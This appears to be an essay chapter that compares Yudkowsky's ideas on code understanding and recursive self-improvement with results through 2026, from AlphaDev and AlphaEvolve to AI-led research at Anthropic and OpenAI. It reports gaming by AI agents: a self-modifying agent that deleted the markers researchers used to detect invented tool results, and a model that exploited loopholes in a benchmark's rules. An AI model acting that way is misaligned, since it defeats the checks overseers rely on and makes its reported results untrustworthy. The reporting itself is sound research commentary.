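Some experiments suggest that explanations help language models learn to program. In 2024 Demin Song and colleagues used a language model to add comments to existing code and found that models trained on the commented version programmed better. In 2023 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small model, phi-1, largely on code selected for its educational value and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6 percent of the problems in the Codex test with about a ninth as many parameters as Codex. The exercises resembled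 the test problems, so the explanations don't fully account for this result.

Codex itself provides evidence on the other side. Chen's team expected it to benefit from starting out as a model trained on ordinary text, but it learned faster without ending up any better than a model trained on code from the beginning. This is evidence against the view that a programmer must first learn from ordinary text. It is weaker evidence against the idea that words help, because the GitHub files were full of English comments and meaningful names, and every test problem included a description in English.

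### What code did for reasoning

Training on code may also have made language models better at tasks other than programming. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code in their training data. Adding code improved reasoning about ordinary text by up to 8.2 percent and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2 percent, both in relative terms.

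Najoung Kim and colleagues studied the more specific skill of keeping track of things that change. A model might read that the key is in box 1 and that someone moves the contents of box 1 to box 3, then have to state what each box contains. Models with additional training on code did this better than their base models, while additional training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. Models could plausibly learn this skill from code because programs constantly store values in variables and move them around.

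Jackson Petty and colleagues varied the share of code in language models' training data. They found that more code helped with arithmetic and with translating sentences into formal structures, but could harm the models' grammar and knowledge of the world. Yudkowsky was probably right that code is a good subject for a young AI to study. But these models were trained on both code and English, and the experiments give no reason to think they would have reasoned better without the English.

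### Recognizing two programs as the same

Yudkowsky's test for a code modality was whether an AI could see a recursive and an iterative Fibonacci program as the same piece of code. In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models 2,400 pairs of programs and asked whether the programs in each pair were equivalent. They illustrate one category of pairs with the same Fibonacci example.

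Half the pairs in each category were equivalent, so guessing would score 50 percent:

| How the programs in a pair differ | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Names of variables (Python) | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Algorithm (Python) | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Algorithm and names of variables (Python) | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Machine instructions rewritten for speed | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Work reorganized for a graphics processor | 52.4% | 62.3% |
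| Statements removed from a long C program | 47.9% | 68.8% |

On pairs like the Fibonacci programs, the best model was therefore wrong about one time in six. Changing the names as well as the algorithm made almost no difference, so the models were not simply matching names. However, the prompts for the Python pairs described the problem in English, which made the task easier than Yudkowsky's test. The task also only required classifying whether the two programs gave the same results, so a model could pass without detecting that one was far slower.

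When two programs looked very different, the models tended to classify them as doing different things. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model overall, correctly identified 90.5 percent of the non-equivalent pairs of graphics-processor programs but only 27.5 percent of the equivalent pairs. OpenAI's earlier o1-mini identified only 2.5 percent of the equivalent pairs. A code modality should prevent models from treating a difference in appearance as a difference in function.

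Small changes could cause the opposite mistake. In one pair of programs that o3-mini had judged correctly, many parts of each program worked on shared memory at the same time, and certain lines made each part wait for the others. When Li and colleagues deleted one of these lines, some parts could read values that others had not yet written, but o3-mini still called the programs equivalent. It corrected itself after a hint about the missing line.

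A later version of the study tested 19 models, and the best scores in the two hardest categories rose to 63.8 and 76.2 percent. Even these models are well over a year old, so the results are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. But they show that a model could write useful programs while its perception of code was still unreliable. An agent can also run two programs on many inputs and compare the outputs, which often exposes a difference but does not prove that the programs are equivalent.

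### Improving code without words

The best evidence that a machine can improve code without human language is AlphaDev, which Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023. They made programming a single-player game. Each move added one instruction in assembly language, which corresponds closely to what a processor executes. AlphaDev scored points for correct results on test inputs and for speed. It learned by playing, using the method DeepMind had used to master chess and Go, in which a neural network suggests promising moves and a search explores where they lead.

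One part of AlphaDev's network processed the instructions written so far, and another processed what those instructions had left in the processor's memory. This gave AlphaDev separate information about how a program was written and what it did, a separation that the post *Sensory modality for code* had described as very difficult. AlphaDev did not need a label for each piece of code because it could run the code and observe the result.

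The team used it on routines that sort a handful of numbers. Suppose that a routine has to put *A*, *B* and *C* in order, and an earlier step has ensured that *B* ≤ *C*. The existing version then worked out the smallest number as min(*A*, *B*, *C*). AlphaDev found a version that works out only

min(*A*, *B*),

which gives the same answer, since *C* cannot be smaller than *B*. This reduced the routine from 18 instructions to 17.

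The new routines sorted short sequences up to 70 percent faster and sequences of more than 250,000 items about 1.7 percent faster. They were added to a standard library for the programming language C++, whose sorting code had not had such a change in over a decade. AlphaDev also found a faster way to compute hashes, short codes that programs use to look up data.

These are real improvements to code that experts had already optimized, but they cover a narrow range of problems. The programs were only tens of instructions long, and people chose the tasks, all of which had a clear test of correctness and an easily measured speed. AlphaDev could not have worked from a complaint that a program was confusing to use. Faster sorting also did not make AlphaDev better at finding the next improvement.

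Shortly after AlphaDev's results appeared, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos showed that a language model could do some of the same work. He asked GPT-4 to go through the instructions for sorting three numbers one at a time, and it found the one that could be removed. This was an easier problem, because he already knew that there was an instruction to remove, which AlphaDev had to discover.

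Another search at Google came closer to improving AI. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues started with a standard program that adjusts a neural network's values during training. They changed its instructions at random, kept the versions that trained small networks better and repeated the process. People then simplified the best result and named it Lion. In one set of experiments, Lion reduced the computing needed to train image models by up to a factor of five. Like AlphaDev, the search used no human language to find the improvement, and it needed people to choose the problem and apply the result.

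### Language models that propose the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, combines this kind of search with language models. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
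2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. Promising versions go into the database for later rounds.

The language model replaces random changes with ones a programmer might think of, and the scoring program filters out its mistakes. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2 × 2 tables of numbers with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48.

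AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own systems. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. It made a piece of code used in training Gemini 23 percent faster. This cut the total training time by 1 percent, which implies that the code had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. The faster training benefited later models, not the Gemini models the system was using. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and the feedback loop as taking months.

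The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, applies the same approach to an agent's own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so Jenny Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. They started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent examined its failures on programming problems and modified its own code. The team tested each new agent and kept the working ones in an archive, and any archived agent could produce further versions.

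After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a selection of SWE-bench problems had risen from 20 to 50 percent. It had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and the ability to make several attempts and choose between them. When the team kept the agent that made the changes fixed, the gains were smaller and tapered off. This is good evidence of recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because the problems tested the same skill, modifying code, that produced the next version.

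However, the language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout. A better way to edit files helps the model use more of what it knows but does not teach it anything, so the gains from this process should eventually run out. Optimizing for scores also led to cheating. In one experiment, the team asked an agent to stop inventing the results of tools it had never run. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

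| System | What proposes changes | What improves | Does the proposer improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | A network trained by playing the game | Short routines for sorting and similar tasks | With practice, but not because of the faster routines |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models | Programs chosen by people | Not during a run, though later Gemini models train slightly faster |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent built around a language model | The agent's own code | The agent's code does, but the language model does not |

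The abilities of Yudkowsky's AI would have been in its source code, so it could rewrite a component and immediately use the better version. A language model's source code is fairly short. Most of its abilities come from billions of numbers set by training, which neither the model nor its developers can edit the way a programmer edits a function. To improve those abilities, an AI has to improve the training data or the training program and then have someone train a new model. This form of self-improvement is slower than the one in Yudkowsky's design, and it produces a successor instead of changing the original AI.

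### AI research in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them by type. Claude studied how each type of work was done, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. Because Claude did both the studying and the grading, the exact percentage may be off, but only a very large grading error could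 explain the whole increase.

OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

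In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in its research organization did 3.1 days of work for every human workday. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also thought overall progress would probably not speed up as much as measures such as the amount of code its researchers contributed.

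Doing part of a job much faster may not speed up the whole job much. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and names computing power as another limit.

The strongest evidence of an overall speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop this from continuing.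 Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

AI agents do worse at research that has no clear measure of success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgment among the things they lack. The researchers plan to repeat their tests regularly to see how quickly better training and tools can change this. They warn that even with these improvements, limited computing power or the need to collect data from real-world experiments could slow progress.

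### How far along the design's scales

Yudkowsky's epochs describe a different kind of AI, but they fit these results reasonably well:

| Scale | Closest epoch in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of code | Third, with some of the fourth | Models invent and test algorithms, including some for training AI |
| Self-improvement | Third | Models keep finding improvements, but people open up most new directions |
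| Division of work | Third, approaching the fourth | AI does a large share, while people set priorities and supply much of the creativity |

*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 post about models competing to speed up a small program that learns to classify images, shows the step from tuning a program to having a new idea about it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, such as having the program go through the images about nine times instead of ten and a half, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. As the title indicates, Fable was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the rules, so a more inventive AI still needs a carefully specified goal.

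Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines it as an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet". Yudkowsky's definition requires only that each improvement make the AI better at producing further ones, and he expected programmers to do much of the work at first. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has probably begun at Anthropic, if METR is right about the cause of the speed-up.

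It is much less clear how quickly the improvements will build on one another. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Yudkowsky warned in 2002 that a second round of improvements does not guarantee a third. A doubling of speed over one year is too little evidence to tell whether the improvements will keep compounding, especially while agents still lack some of the creativity and judgment that open-ended research requires.
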